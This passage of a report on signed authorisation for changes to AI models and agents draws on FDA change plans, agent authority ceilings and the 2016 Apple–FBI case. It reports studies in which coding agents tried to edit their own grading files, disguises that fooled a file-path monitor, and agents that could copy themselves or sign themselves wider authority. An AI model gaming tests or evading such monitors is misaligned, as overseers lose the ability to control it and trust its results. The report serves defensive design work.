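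*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update made under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data. Before deployment, the manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for subgroups of patients. Because the plan covered the update, the manufacturer could release it without the FDA reviewing these results first.

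### A plan compared with a token

| Part of a token | Nearest equivalent in a plan | What a gate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Current model state | The device that the FDA authorised | A digest of the version each update replaces |
| Permitted protocol, including its tests | The plan, which the FDA's letter cites by title and version number | A digest of the plan, and signed test results |
| Scope | The description of modifications | A list of the files that may change |
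| Counter | None; one plan covers many updates | A number for each update |
| Expiry | None | An end date |
| Approver's signature | The FDA's authorisation letter | A signature that software can check |

A version number is weaker than a digest because two different documents can both carry the label "version 3". The FDA holds a clean copy of the final plan, so an inspector could find a discrepancy later, but a gate that checked the digest would detect it before the update took effect.

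A plan most resembles the session token suggested earlier for models that learn continuously, since both authorise every version that a procedure can produce. The FDA will consider plans for devices that retrain automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates. Unlike a session token, a plan has no expiry date. One would be useful because hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change, so a test that was adequate when the FDA authorised the plan may be inadequate five years later.

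To turn a plan into a token scheme, the FDA could sign the plan's digest once, and a second approver could sign a short token for each update. Each update's token would name the version that the update replaces and carry its own counter and expiry time. The hospital that runs the device would be a sensible place for the gate, since it did not make the update and has a strong interest in refusing a bad one.

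### Records, inspections and penalties

Neither section 515C nor the 2024 edition requires a signature, cryptographic or otherwise, on a plan or on an update made under it. The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to review, approve and document design changes. Any signature on those documents would identify the person who took responsibility, but the device would not check it before installing an update. The FDA also asks manufacturers what cybersecurity measures will apply to updates, and refers them to other guidance for the details.

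The system relies on legal liability and on records of data, tests and approvals, which the manufacturer keeps and the FDA can inspect. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA must refuse a plan in an application for approval if the manufacturing methods or facilities do not meet the quality rules, and in some cases may refuse one in an application for clearance. A new version of the quality rules, based on an international standard, took effect on 2 February 2026, and the FDA considers its requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

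Most of these penalties apply only after a bad update has reached patients, whereas a gate could block the update beforehand. However, the law also covers misconduct that a gate cannot detect. If a manufacturer invents test results and an authorised person signs them, the gate will accept them, but an inspector who asks for the underlying patient records may find that there are none.

### What a gate could check and what needs judgement

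A gate could do a fair amount of the checking in the patient monitor example. It could confirm the device's version and the plan's digest, verify that a named laboratory had signed the test report, and recalculate the confidence interval from the reported counts. If the manufacturer had registered a digest of the test data before training, the gate could confirm that the laboratory used those data, and its log could show how often anyone had used them. It could also compare hashed identifiers to look for patients who were in both the training and test data, but this would miss a patient with different identifiers at two hospitals.

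No gate could check whether the test patients represented the people the device will serve, because that depends on medical knowledge and on facts about hospitals that may not be in any file. People also have to judge whether the reference standard is sound, whether a failed test really had an unrelated cause, and whether a new feature changes what the device is for.

An approver can turn some of this judgement into rules beforehand. A plan might require at least 200 test patients over 75, from at least five hospitals that supplied no training data, and a gate could count both. Somebody still has to judge whether 200 patients and five hospitals are enough. The gate also relies on the ages and hospital names in the file being correct, so the laboratory that signs the report should check them against the original records.

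### Changes determined beforehand under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, for every "substantial modification". A change does not need a new assessment if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

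The Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be, so it is unclear whether a phrase such as "periodic retraining on new data" would be enough. A gate could not enforce that phrase, because it contains no limit or test. The FDA's guidance is more useful for a gate because it calls for specific changes, test methods and pass marks. Medical devices in the EU also come under separate device rules, which have no direct equivalent of substantial modification, so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update in two ways.

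### Limits enforced in software: Interactive Training 2

Software can enforce some limits of this kind while a model is training. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that lets people, scripts and language models adjust a training run in progress. The system does not apply to deployed models, but it shows how a program can restrict changes to a list that someone wrote beforehand.

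The training application first declares which settings may change, each with a data type and an optional minimum and maximum. It also declares the permitted actions, such as saving a checkpoint or running an evaluation. Change requests go into a single queue and wait until training reaches a control point, a place in the code where the programmer has decided that changes are safe. The system then applies or rejects the requests one at a time and records each result before the next training step. Only humans may take destructive actions or change the configuration of the language model that helps steer the run.

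A journal records each request's source, contents, time and outcome. At 6:01:46 in one run, a language model asked to save a checkpoint. The application did so at the next control point, and two seconds later the journal recorded a checkpoint from step 200 with its test score. Across five training tasks, the journals contain 1,207 successful actions from 47 rounds in which a language model helped to steer. Zhang and colleagues note that this number does not measure the quality of the decisions.

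The system is less strict than a gate for modification tokens should be. If a request falls outside the permitted range, the software applies the nearest limit instead. In the sample code, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can go up to 0.01, so a request for 0.5 would set it to 0.01. That is more than 300 times the starting rate in one of the demonstrations and would probably ruin that run. A gate should reject such a request, and an approver should set a much narrower range.

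The paper describes no signatures on requests, so the journal's record of who asked for a change is only as reliable as the server that keeps it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Training stops while the language model generates its answer, and the system cannot yet handle an answer that arrives after training has moved on. With a token, the system could detect a late request of this kind, because the token's digest would no longer match the model. Programmers also remain responsible for checking any actions they add. Zhang and colleagues say that ranges, permissions and human controls cannot guarantee safe decisions, and that high-stakes uses also need approval gates, resource limits, rollback policies and task-specific safety checks.

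## Agents that change themselves: authority signed by the operator

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file system, an email account or a payment service. Some agents also change themselves while they work, and may rewrite their own prompts, write new tools or retrain their weights. This is a problem for ordinary authorisation, in which an operator tests one configuration and then gives the agent a credential. The credential keeps working after the agent changes, even though the operator never tested the new configuration.

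### Permission for a configuration that no longer exists

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It lists a changed prompt or model among the events that should lead an operator to revoke an agent's credentials. Permissions can also drift without any change to the code, as when an operator approves an agent that reads a calendar and the agent later gains access to email. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval then.

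An expiry time only partly solves the problem, because a token can outlast the task it was meant for, and a call that made sense as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. The survey found no standard way to withdraw authority when a task changes midway. One system in the survey, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, attaches permissions to a service role that the agent takes on. An agent would presumably keep that role after someone rewrote its prompt.

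One remedy is to tie the credential to a hash of the configuration. For tools, Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version and a hash of its schema (the formal description of the inputs it accepts), and reviewing the policy whenever either changes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites certificates that cover the whole agent, where a change to its list of models, tools and permissions can void the certificate.

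This resembles the token gate's check on the running model, except that it controls the right to act instead of the right to make a change. It should work well for an agent that changes once a month, but an agent that saves a new skill every hour would have to stop each time until someone signed a new certificate. The survey warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them mechanically or grant standing permission.

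### A frozen mandate

In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose the reverse arrangement, in which the operator fixes what the agent may do and the agent may change everything else about itself. The fixed part is a file called the seed, S, which contains the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and its authority ceiling (the most it may ever do). The system computes the digest H = h(S) every time the agent starts, and anyone with the seed can recompute it. Weights, memory, skills and tool versions are outside the seed, so the agent can change them without affecting H.

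A gate then checks every action the agent proposes and works out what effects it might have, such as writing source code, reading a secret, altering a test or editing a policy. The gate allows the action only if the operator has granted all of those effects. It doesn't rely on the agent's own description of the action, so if the agent labels an edit "update value" but the edit changes a test file, the gate treats it as altering a test.

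Actions that are safe separately can be harmful in combination. An operator might allow an agent to read a secret and to send data over the network, but a program that does one after the other could leak the secret. The combined effects of the two actions are still within L, so the gate can refuse the program only if the system counts the flow of secret data to the network as a separate effect. Qin and colleagues prove that an agent can build any number of skills from approved actions without exceeding L, provided that the system accounts for the effects of every basic action and every such interaction. In practice, someone has to identify those interactions in advance.

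To widen the agent's authority, the operator signs

(H, S, S′, reason, time, nonce)

where S′ is the new seed. This is much like a modification token for a finished result. H identifies the current version, S′ is the exact replacement, and the nonce guards against reuse. The new seed should also be far easier to review than a new set of weights, because an approver can read it and compare it with the old one.

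The agent can narrow its authority without the operator's signature, but a change that removes one permission and adds another still requires the signature. Narrowing alters the seed and therefore the digest, so an outsider who sees an unfamiliar H has to compare the old and new seeds to learn whether the agent gained or lost authority. An agent could also give up so much authority that it became useless, and the operator would then have to sign a change to restore that authority.

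### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem limits the probability that the agent ever exceeds its ceiling during a run in which the gate makes n decisions:

Pr(at least one action exceeds L) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the chance that the gate's monitor, which works out the effects, misses an effect at least once. The second is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and the third is the chance that someone forges the digest or substitutes another seed behind it. Every action goes through the same gate, which allows only effects in L, so a forbidden action requires one of these three failures. The probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

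The formula doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. If the agent learns the wrong lesson, it may propose more forbidden actions, but the gate will still block them. This holds only if the agent can't write to the seed, the stored signatures or the gate's code, and the monitor can identify every effect an action could have. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no method can identify every effect for arbitrary programs, and they claim to do it only for restricted kinds of action.

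Their conclusion that the remaining problem no longer grows with the agent's competence seems too strong. The formula contains no term for the agent's skill because δ_A(n) has to cover every possible agent, including one that searches for the monitor's blind spots. A capable agent might find a blind spot on the first day that a clumsy one might never find. Long runs also increase the risk. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping past the monitor, an agent that took 10,000 actions would have a 63% chance of exceeding its authority at least once.

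### Tests on agents that repair code

Qin and colleagues tested the gate on two small language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model received a folder with a faulty program and a failing check, and could write to any file under any label. When a model's repairs didn't work, the system sent it a message that the check was still failing.

Without the gate, Mistral tried in 27% of runs to edit a file used to grade its work, and Qwen tried in 31%. Each model rarely or never tried this on tasks it could solve honestly, but it tried in all 12 runs of its hardest task. None of these edits made the check pass. With the gate on, no forbidden edit went through.

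That zero is weak evidence because the monitor's labels determined both which edits the gate blocked and which edits counted as violations. Qin and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say the zero follows from the gate's construction.

A separate, more informative test of the monitor used 32 attacks, with eight disguises for each of four targets (a grading file, a secret, a policy and a log). A blocklist of forbidden names let 24 through, and a search for forbidden text let 16 through. A monitor that worked out the true file path before the program ran missed eight. In those, the program named one path but changed or read another, for example by writing a temporary file and then renaming it. The strongest monitor also watched which files the program opened as it ran, and caught all 32.

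The results were the same for all four targets, so the test effectively covered eight disguises, all chosen by the monitor's designers. The strongest monitor also watched only the agent's own process. If the agent started a second program, the operator would need another tool to watch that program's files, which Qin and colleagues describe as a possible extension.

The gate did not seem to make the models worse at producing real fixes. On one task, Qwen fixed the program in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On each model's hardest task, no run produced a real fix, with or without the gate.

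Qin and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn from refusals. Three small models each wrote a general rule from a record of blocked actions, then applied it to new tasks. Forbidden proposals fell from 34% to zero for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen and from 55% to 43% for Phi-3.5-mini. With only seven new tasks per model, none of these falls was statistically significant. Rules based on records with the reasons scrambled worked as well or better, which suggests that the models had mostly learned to be cautious. Safety here does not depend on the rule, so a poor rule only leads to more refusals.

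### Signing authority or signing weights

The case for signing an agent's authority is strongest when the agent learns continually, because a token on its weights would be out of date almost at once. A mandate changes less often, and its ceiling applies whatever caused the agent's behaviour, be it retraining, a hidden instruction on a web page or a new model from the provider.

But the gate can only block harm that someone has described as a forbidden effect. The Grok replies about South Africa in May 2025 were ordinary posts, which the bot had permission to make. Similarly, Akhtyamov's simulated credit agent largely stopped raising alarms when its changes were poorly tested. An authority ceiling would not have prevented this, because clearing customers was part of the agent's job, but a stricter test of each change did.

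The two approaches would handle some common events differently:

| Event | Token on the model state | Signed authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a skill | Needs a token if the digest covers skills | Needs no approval |
| The agent tries to edit its own tests | Token gate does not examine the action | Effect gate refuses |
| An employee adds a political instruction to the prompt | Token gate refuses | Resulting posts go through, because posting is permitted |
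| The agent gains access to email | Needs a token if the digest covers the tool list | Needs a signature if sending email exceeds the ceiling |
| A provider replaces a hosted model | Change can go unnoticed | Change can go unnoticed, but the new model has the same ceiling |

An operator can use both. The insurer's letter-drafting model needs a token on the model state, because the harm would come from the wording of its letters. If the insurer also let an agent pay claims, it would need a ceiling on payments too. The agent could still save notes and learn new skills without approval, as long as they stayed outside the digest of the model state.

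### Replacing, copying and restoring agents

A digest of the configuration can't distinguish between two identical copies, which matters when agents can copy themselves. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and occupy one place in the live system. It produces two modified versions of itself. Each passes the check for an acceptable successor and inherits the original permissions, so together they can spend 200 units. If one keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send data outside the organisation, together they could do something that nobody authorised.

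Zhu and Wang propose recording agents' authority in a ledger that the agents can't alter. Each new version of an agent gets a new number and a record of its parent. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger withdraws the old version's authority and activates the new one's in a single step, so a crash can't leave both active.

When an agent makes copies of itself, the copies share its remaining authority. If it has spent 30 of its 100 units, two copies could receive 40 and 30. The ledger can assign certain permissions to only one copy. A restored version counts as a new one, so rollback does not bring back money or permissions already spent or withdrawn.

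If the operator revokes an ancestor's permission, every version that inherited that permission also loses it. A copy that was offline at the time receives notice of the revocation when it next attempts a protected action. It can regain the permission only through a new grant that doesn't derive from the revoked one.

In a small published test, Zhu and Wang ran 32 decisions through two implementations, and all 64 results matched the rules. The system also behaved correctly in more difficult conditions, including 16 simulated crashes and 32 sequences of competing requests. They repeated the decisions with one modified agent from each of two existing self-improvement systems. The tests are good evidence that software can implement the rules, but they show little about how the ledger would perform with thousands of agents. The prototype lacks public-key signatures and sender verification, so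 an operator would have to add both.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can also become wrong when the agent stays the same but the rules around it change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with programs that had to check permissions before acting. Three language models repeatedly edited these programs, for example to make them cheaper to run, and every version had to pass a full set of tests. After four rounds, the researchers added a kind of permission rule that the tests had not covered.

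In one example, an edited program saved the result of its permission check and checked again only when the version number on its local token changed. Someone could withdraw permission higher up without changing that number, and the edited program then kept acting without permission. The original program was slower but remained correct because it checked every time.

The new rule made 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to skip work that was still permitted, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. When the system used old test results to choose which version to run, 22 of the 72 runs ended with an unsafe program. Requiring versions to pass the current tests reduced that number to zero on those tests, although up to two programs failed a separate set. Rechecking only the version that the language model would edit next left the number at 22.

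Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in 48 runs with components from existing self-improvement software. Old scores kept 22 unsafe programs in service through 100 rounds of editing, even though each archive already contained a correct program.

A modification token could fail in the same way. Its signature, digests, counter and expiry time could all be valid even though the tests behind the approval were out of date. One solution is to add to the token a digest, H(R), of the current permission rules and tests. When either changed, the gate would refuse every token that contained the old digest. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest recording which rules each test used and rechecking versions when those rules change.

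A frozen authority ceiling would probably not have caught the outdated program either, because the ceiling covers kinds of action. The program was still allowed to take that kind of action, but its permission in one particular case had changed.

The gate described earlier keeps the current model when an update fails its checks, which can leave an unsafe model running. Zhang and colleagues recorded 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, while returning to the original program made it safe. A gate therefore needs an approved fallback that passes the current tests, and it should stop the agent if no such version exists.

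The protocol should also specify which version to edit. Three language models had six rounds to repair 42 unsafe programs. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the current version each round, compared with one when they edited the original.

These were small, controlled tasks in which the experimenters knew the correct rules. In a related experiment, running costs still fell by an average of more than 43% with full testing, excluding the cost of the tests.

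Outdated tests can also block a good change. In Akhtyamov's simulation, they caused the gate to reject the exactly correct repair 470 times. Someone in the compliance team would have to write the new rule as code before the system could test repairs correctly, and a mistake in that code would direct every later change towards the wrong goal.

### Changes made by the model provider

Akhtyamov's design would also pin the language model by its digest, but the simulation did not test this because it had no language model. The digest and the verified logs cover only the operator's own changes, so they would not reveal if a provider replaced a hosted model.

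Akhtyamov suggests tracking behaviour with fixed model versions, recorded tool responses and regular test prompts. Test prompts may miss a replacement, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model is unchanged. Qin and colleagues gave 24 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, and both gave the same answers on all three attempts. A harder set might work better, because these questions were too easy to separate the models and the correct answer was always the first option.

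### Keeping the signing key out of the agent's reach

None of these controls works if the agent can use the signing key, because it could sign a wider authority for itself and the gate would accept it. The agent could do the same if it replaced the gate's public key with its own. The signing key and the gate therefore have to be somewhere the agent can't write or run commands.

The designs mostly assume this separation. Qin and colleagues make it a condition of their theorem. Zhu and Wang assume an attacker can control the agent's model, code and memory, but not the ledger or the component that carries out protected actions. Their proofs also require every protected action to go through that component, because the ledger can't stop an agent from spending money if it has another route to the bank account.

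Coding agents make the separation harder because they need to write files and run programs. In the test of Qin and colleagues' monitor, one of the four targets was a policy file, and the monitor that checked paths only in advance missed two of the eight attacks on that file. One successful edit to the real policy could change every later decision the gate made. An operator should therefore also protect the gate's files with a separate account or machine, and keep the key on a device that requires a person to confirm each signature.

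An agent that can't sign a request itself can still ask a person to sign it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "allow this action?" doesn't show people what authority they are delegating. They propose showing the person the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and letting the person narrow the request. If the agent asks for a wider mandate, the approver should also see every difference between the old seed and the new one.

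A second reviewer helps only if the agent doesn't control that reviewer. Zhu and Wang judge reviewers' independence by who controls them, so approvals from several accounts the agent controls don't count as independent. Their prototype looks up each account's controller in a fixed list, and whoever writes the list has to know who really controls each account.

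## When the operator holds the key: Apple and the 2016 court order

If an AI agent doesn't hold the signing key, a person or company does, and someone else may be able to force them to use it. Apple faced this problem in 2016, when a US court ordered it to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone by writing and signing special software. The iPhone's update system is probably the most familiar working example of a modification token, although it authorises software rather than a model.

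### How an iPhone accepts new software

An iPhone can install a new version of its operating system only after Apple approves that version for that particular phone. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the exchange:

1. The phone sends Apple's authorisation server a digest of each part of the new software, a nonce and its Exclusive Chip Identification (ECID), a 64-bit number unique to its processor.
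2. The server compares the digests with a list of the versions that Apple currently permits.
3. If they match, the server adds the ECID, signs the result and sends it back.
4. When the phone starts, it checks that the signature is Apple's, and that the software's digest and its own ECID match what Apple signed.

The last step depends on a check built into the hardware. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the phone first runs code that was fixed in read-only memory when the chip was made. This code contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the next program, which then checks the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone stops starting up and enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

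Suppose Apple fixes a security flaw and stops signing the old version, and a thief wants to put that version back on a stolen phone to exploit the flaw. Apple's server won't sign the old version because it is no longer on the list. A reply that the thief saved from an earlier installation contains the wrong nonce, and a signed copy from another phone contains the wrong ECID. If the thief attaches a signature for the current version to the old software, the digests don't match. Apple doesn't treat the ECID as a secret, and doesn't need to, because knowing it doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

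Apple's signature approves the end result of an update, because it covers the digests of the exact software to be installed. Unlike the token described earlier, it doesn't specify the version the phone is running now, so it permits a move from any version to the approved one. It also needs no expiry time, because the phone requests permission at the moment of installation and the nonce ties the reply to that request. Apple can block future installations of a version by removing it from its list, though phones already running that version can presumably still start.

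A gate for models could also request a fresh token from the approver's server just before each change. This would have closed the three-hour gap between approval and installation in the invented insurance example. But nobody could update a model while the server was down. Apple's devices similarly need a connection to Apple for every update.

### What the FBI wanted Apple to sign

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people and injured 22 others in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police that day. The FBI recovered Farook's iPhone 5c, which belonged to his employer, the county health department. The FBI had a search warrant and the department's consent, but nobody knew the passcode.

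The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) explains why the FBI couldn't try every passcode on Farook's phone. The phone combined the passcode with a secret number built into its processor to decrypt the data, so agents had to test guesses on the phone itself. After ten wrong guesses, the operating system could destroy the material needed for decryption, and a recent backup suggested that this feature was switched on. If the passcode had four digits, ten guesses would have covered 0.1% of the possibilities. The software also imposed delays, from one minute after the fifth wrong guess to an hour after the ninth, and agents had to type each guess by hand.

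All of these obstacles were in the operating system, so a different operating system could leave them out. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to disable the erase function, let the FBI submit guesses electronically and remove the delays that Apple's software added. The order suggested that Apple provide a signed software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory, leave the installed system and Farook's data unchanged, and work only on this phone. Apple could keep the phone at its premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely. The company had five business days to ask for relief.

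The FBI had the phone, the owner's consent and plenty of technical skill, but it couldn't make the phone run software that Apple hadn't signed. The U.S. government (2016) told the court that its agents also lacked Apple's source code, the human-readable text of the operating system. Apple's signing requirement had therefore stopped an opponent with a laboratory and unlimited physical access to the phone. It also made Apple the obvious company to ask for anyone who wanted to change the phone's software.

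### The legal arguments

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it would be and whether its help was necessary.

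The government argued that all three considerations favoured the order. Apple had written the software that blocked the search and controlled what could run on the phone. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and it had more than 100,000 employees. The government also argued that only Apple could provide the signature.

Apple (2016) answered that the Act only fills gaps in court procedure and can't give investigators a power that Congress has declined to give them. Congress had passed a law in 1994 that limited the help communications companies must provide. Apple also said its case differed from earlier ones, in which telephone companies used equipment and methods they already had. The programming in one of those cases took less than a minute, whereas Apple would have had to create a new operating system that it considered too dangerous to exist.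 Apple also argued that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. The government disputed this, arguing that the order concerned what the software did and left Apple free to write it as it liked.

### Whether one signature could stay one signature

Apple and the government also disagreed about whether Apple could confine the software to a single phone, which is the part of the dispute most relevant to tokens. The government pointed out that the file would contain the phone's ECID. If somebody stole the file and changed the ECID to match another phone's, Apple's signature would no longer verify. The government called the source code and the signing key "the keys to the kingdom" and argued that if Apple could protect those, it could protect this file too.

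Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, disagreed in a sworn statement that the company filed with the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (Hanna, 2016). He explained that Apple builds one operating system for each phone model and adds a device-specific signature during installation. Once the version the FBI wanted existed, Apple could probably prepare it for another phone of the same model in minutes, and so could an attacker with sufficient access.

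Both claims can be true. The ECID stops a thief who has the file but can't sign software from using it on another phone. It doesn't stop Apple from signing the same software for other phones. Similarly, the scope field of a modification token limits what that token permits, but not how many tokens the approver issues.

Apple expected more requests and quoted the FBI's director, James Comey, who had told Congress that the bureau would "of course" return to the courts in other cases. The government replied that judges would decide those cases on their own facts and that nobody could predict the cost of complying. That may be legally right, but it means that after the first signature, judges would have been the main protection for other phones, because most of the engineering work would already have been done.

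A footnote in the government's brief suggested that Apple might hand over its source code and signing key instead if it wanted to save its programmers the work. The government said it had not asked for them because it thought Apple would like that even less. It cited a 2014 appeals court decision upholding penalties against a company that had failed to comply with an order to help investigators, including by producing an encryption key. Apple read the footnote as a threat and called the security implications catastrophic.

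If a court orders a signature, the key-holder can at least examine the software and object. With a copy of the key, the government could have signed software for any iPhone without telling Apple. It would still have needed to write working software, and it acknowledged Apple's view that outsiders knew too little about Apple's systems to do this well.

### How the case ended

Apple (2016) asked the court on 25 February to cancel the order, and the court scheduled a hearing for 22 March. The government then got into the phone without Apple's help. It filed a status report on 28 March, and the *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) cancelled the original order for "good cause". The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the cancellation to 29 March. The court never decided whether Apple's objections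 were correct, so an appeals court had no decision to review.

A similar case in New York ended much the same way. On 29 February, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock another iPhone, and the government asked a higher judge to reconsider. Parker (2018), in *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*, records that someone then gave investigators the passcode, and the judge dismissed the request as moot on 25 April. Neither case settled whether a US court can compel a company to sign software.

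### Controlling the key and controlling the gate

If Apple had complied, the signature would have been genuine, the ECID would have matched, and the phone would have run the FBI's software. A signature proves that someone used the key to approve a change. It can't restrain the key-holder or anyone who can compel the key-holder, such as a court, a chief executive or a criminal. Neuenschwander warned that the employees who built the software could be threatened by people who wanted to use it.

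An organisation can have the power to sign any change and, separately, the power to replace or skip the gate. Apple could sign any change to the phone's software, but its power to replace or skip the gate was limited because the first check was fixed in a chip that the customer owned. Apple therefore couldn't change the software without using its key.

The fixed part of the gate, however, checked only that Apple had signed the next program. Apple wrote and signed the software that made the later checks, so it could have signed a version without them. The gate could also have flaws. Both sides discussed ways people had run unapproved software on iPhones, and Neuenschwander cited one that had appeared four days before his statement.

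The operator of a hosted model can usually both sign a change and bypass the gate that checks signatures, since it holds the key and runs the gate on its own servers. To bypass the gate, it can replace the gate's public key, delete the checks or load different weights with another program. A court could therefore order the operator to change the model without mentioning the key.

| | Operator holds the key | Outside approver holds the key |
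|---|---|---|
| **Operator controls the gate** | Operator can sign any change or skip the check | Operator can't sign, but can skip the check |
| **Operator can't alter the gate** | Operator can make any change, but must sign it | Operator needs the approver's signature |

Most hosted models belong in the top left of this table, and Apple's position with the iPhone was close to the bottom left. The insurer in the earlier example gave its signing key to an auditor, but if the insurer also ran the gate, it belongs in the top right. The auditor's key would then protect customers much better from a careless insurer than from a dishonest one.

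Even in the bottom-right case, a court can order the approver to sign. Threshold signing makes this harder because the court would have to compel several key-holders, perhaps in different countries.

Another approach is to make the operator's signature insufficient. The U.S. government mentioned reports that Apple was redesigning the iPhone to make itself unable to comply with similar orders. For example, a phone could require the user's passcode before accepting new software. With that design, Apple's signature alone wouldn't have let the FBI install new software. A gate for a model could require the customer's approval as well as the operator's, provided the operator couldn't remove that requirement.

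### What a self-held key still achieves

An operator that holds its own key and runs its own gate can still gain a good deal from signing changes, most clearly protection from outsiders. An attacker who steals a password and copies new weights onto a server can't make the gate accept them without a token.

This works only if the attacker can't reach the key or edit the gate. The operator should keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and can sign without releasing them. The module prevents the attacker from copying the key, but it may still sign a malicious request from an authorised computer, so important changes need the same human confirmation as an agent's requests.

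A self-held key can also stop an employee from acting alone, as one did in changing Grok's prompt in May 2025. This works only if the people who can approve changes are not the people who maintain the gate. An engineer who can do both has the same two powers as the operator and is restrained only by company policy. Even with the roles separated, two employees who cooperate might get a change through.

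Requiring a signature also forces someone to act deliberately. Because Farook's phone wouldn't run unsigned software, the government had to ask Apple for help, and Apple had time to refuse and explain why. Apple signed nothing in the six weeks between the order and its cancellation. On older versions of the operating system, Apple could extract data without a passcode, and it had done so for investigators for years when courts ordered it to. This suggests that resisting is easier when complying requires something new. Once an organisation has a procedure for a certain kind of request, approval can become routine.

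The operator keeps this benefit only if someone deliberately approves each version before it is signed. Apple's server signs automatically whenever a phone asks for a permitted version, so the decision comes earlier, when someone adds that version to the list of permitted versions. An operator whose build system signs every new model would need a similar decision before signing. Otherwise, the signature would show only that the build system had run.

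The last benefit of signatures is that they leave a record. If a harmful change carries a valid signature, the operator can't easily blame an outsider without admitting that someone stole or misused its key. But the signature doesn't help the public if nobody outside the operator sees it. The Department of Justice noted that investigators usually seek orders like the one against Apple without notifying the company first, so the approval of a change for one device or one customer could easily stay private.

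The operator therefore needs a log that it can't rewrite, with copies held by others, and the gate should reject any change that isn't already in the log. The key must also stay in its module, since anyone with a copy could sign changes elsewhere without logging them.

An operator that skips the gate can also skip the log. To catch this, an outsider would have to compare the running model with the latest log entry, using a measurement of the model that the operator couldn't fake.

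## Splitting the key: The Update Framework

In May and June 2023, hackers used a Microsoft signing key to forge authentication tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. They used the tokens to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US government and industry experts, links it to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). An authentication token gives access to an account and doesn't change software, but a mail server relies on its signature much as a gate relies on the signature of a modification token.

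Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and it should have worked only for personal accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its keys for personal and business accounts in one place without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the personal key. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

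The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because it had an access log that came only with a more expensive licence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys for personal accounts by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process was linked to a major outage. No system warned staff that an old key was still active. When the board completed its review in March 2024, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft and still didn't know how or when it had happened.

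The board recommended that cloud companies replace keys automatically and often, store them in isolated systems, use separate keys for separate customers, and log all access to them. It also recommended that companies record every token they issue and check that record before accepting one. A gate could likewise check modification tokens against the approver's records, so a thief with the key would also have to get a false entry into those records. These measures make theft harder or less damaging, but approving a change still requires only one key.

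### Four roles and what each stolen key is worth

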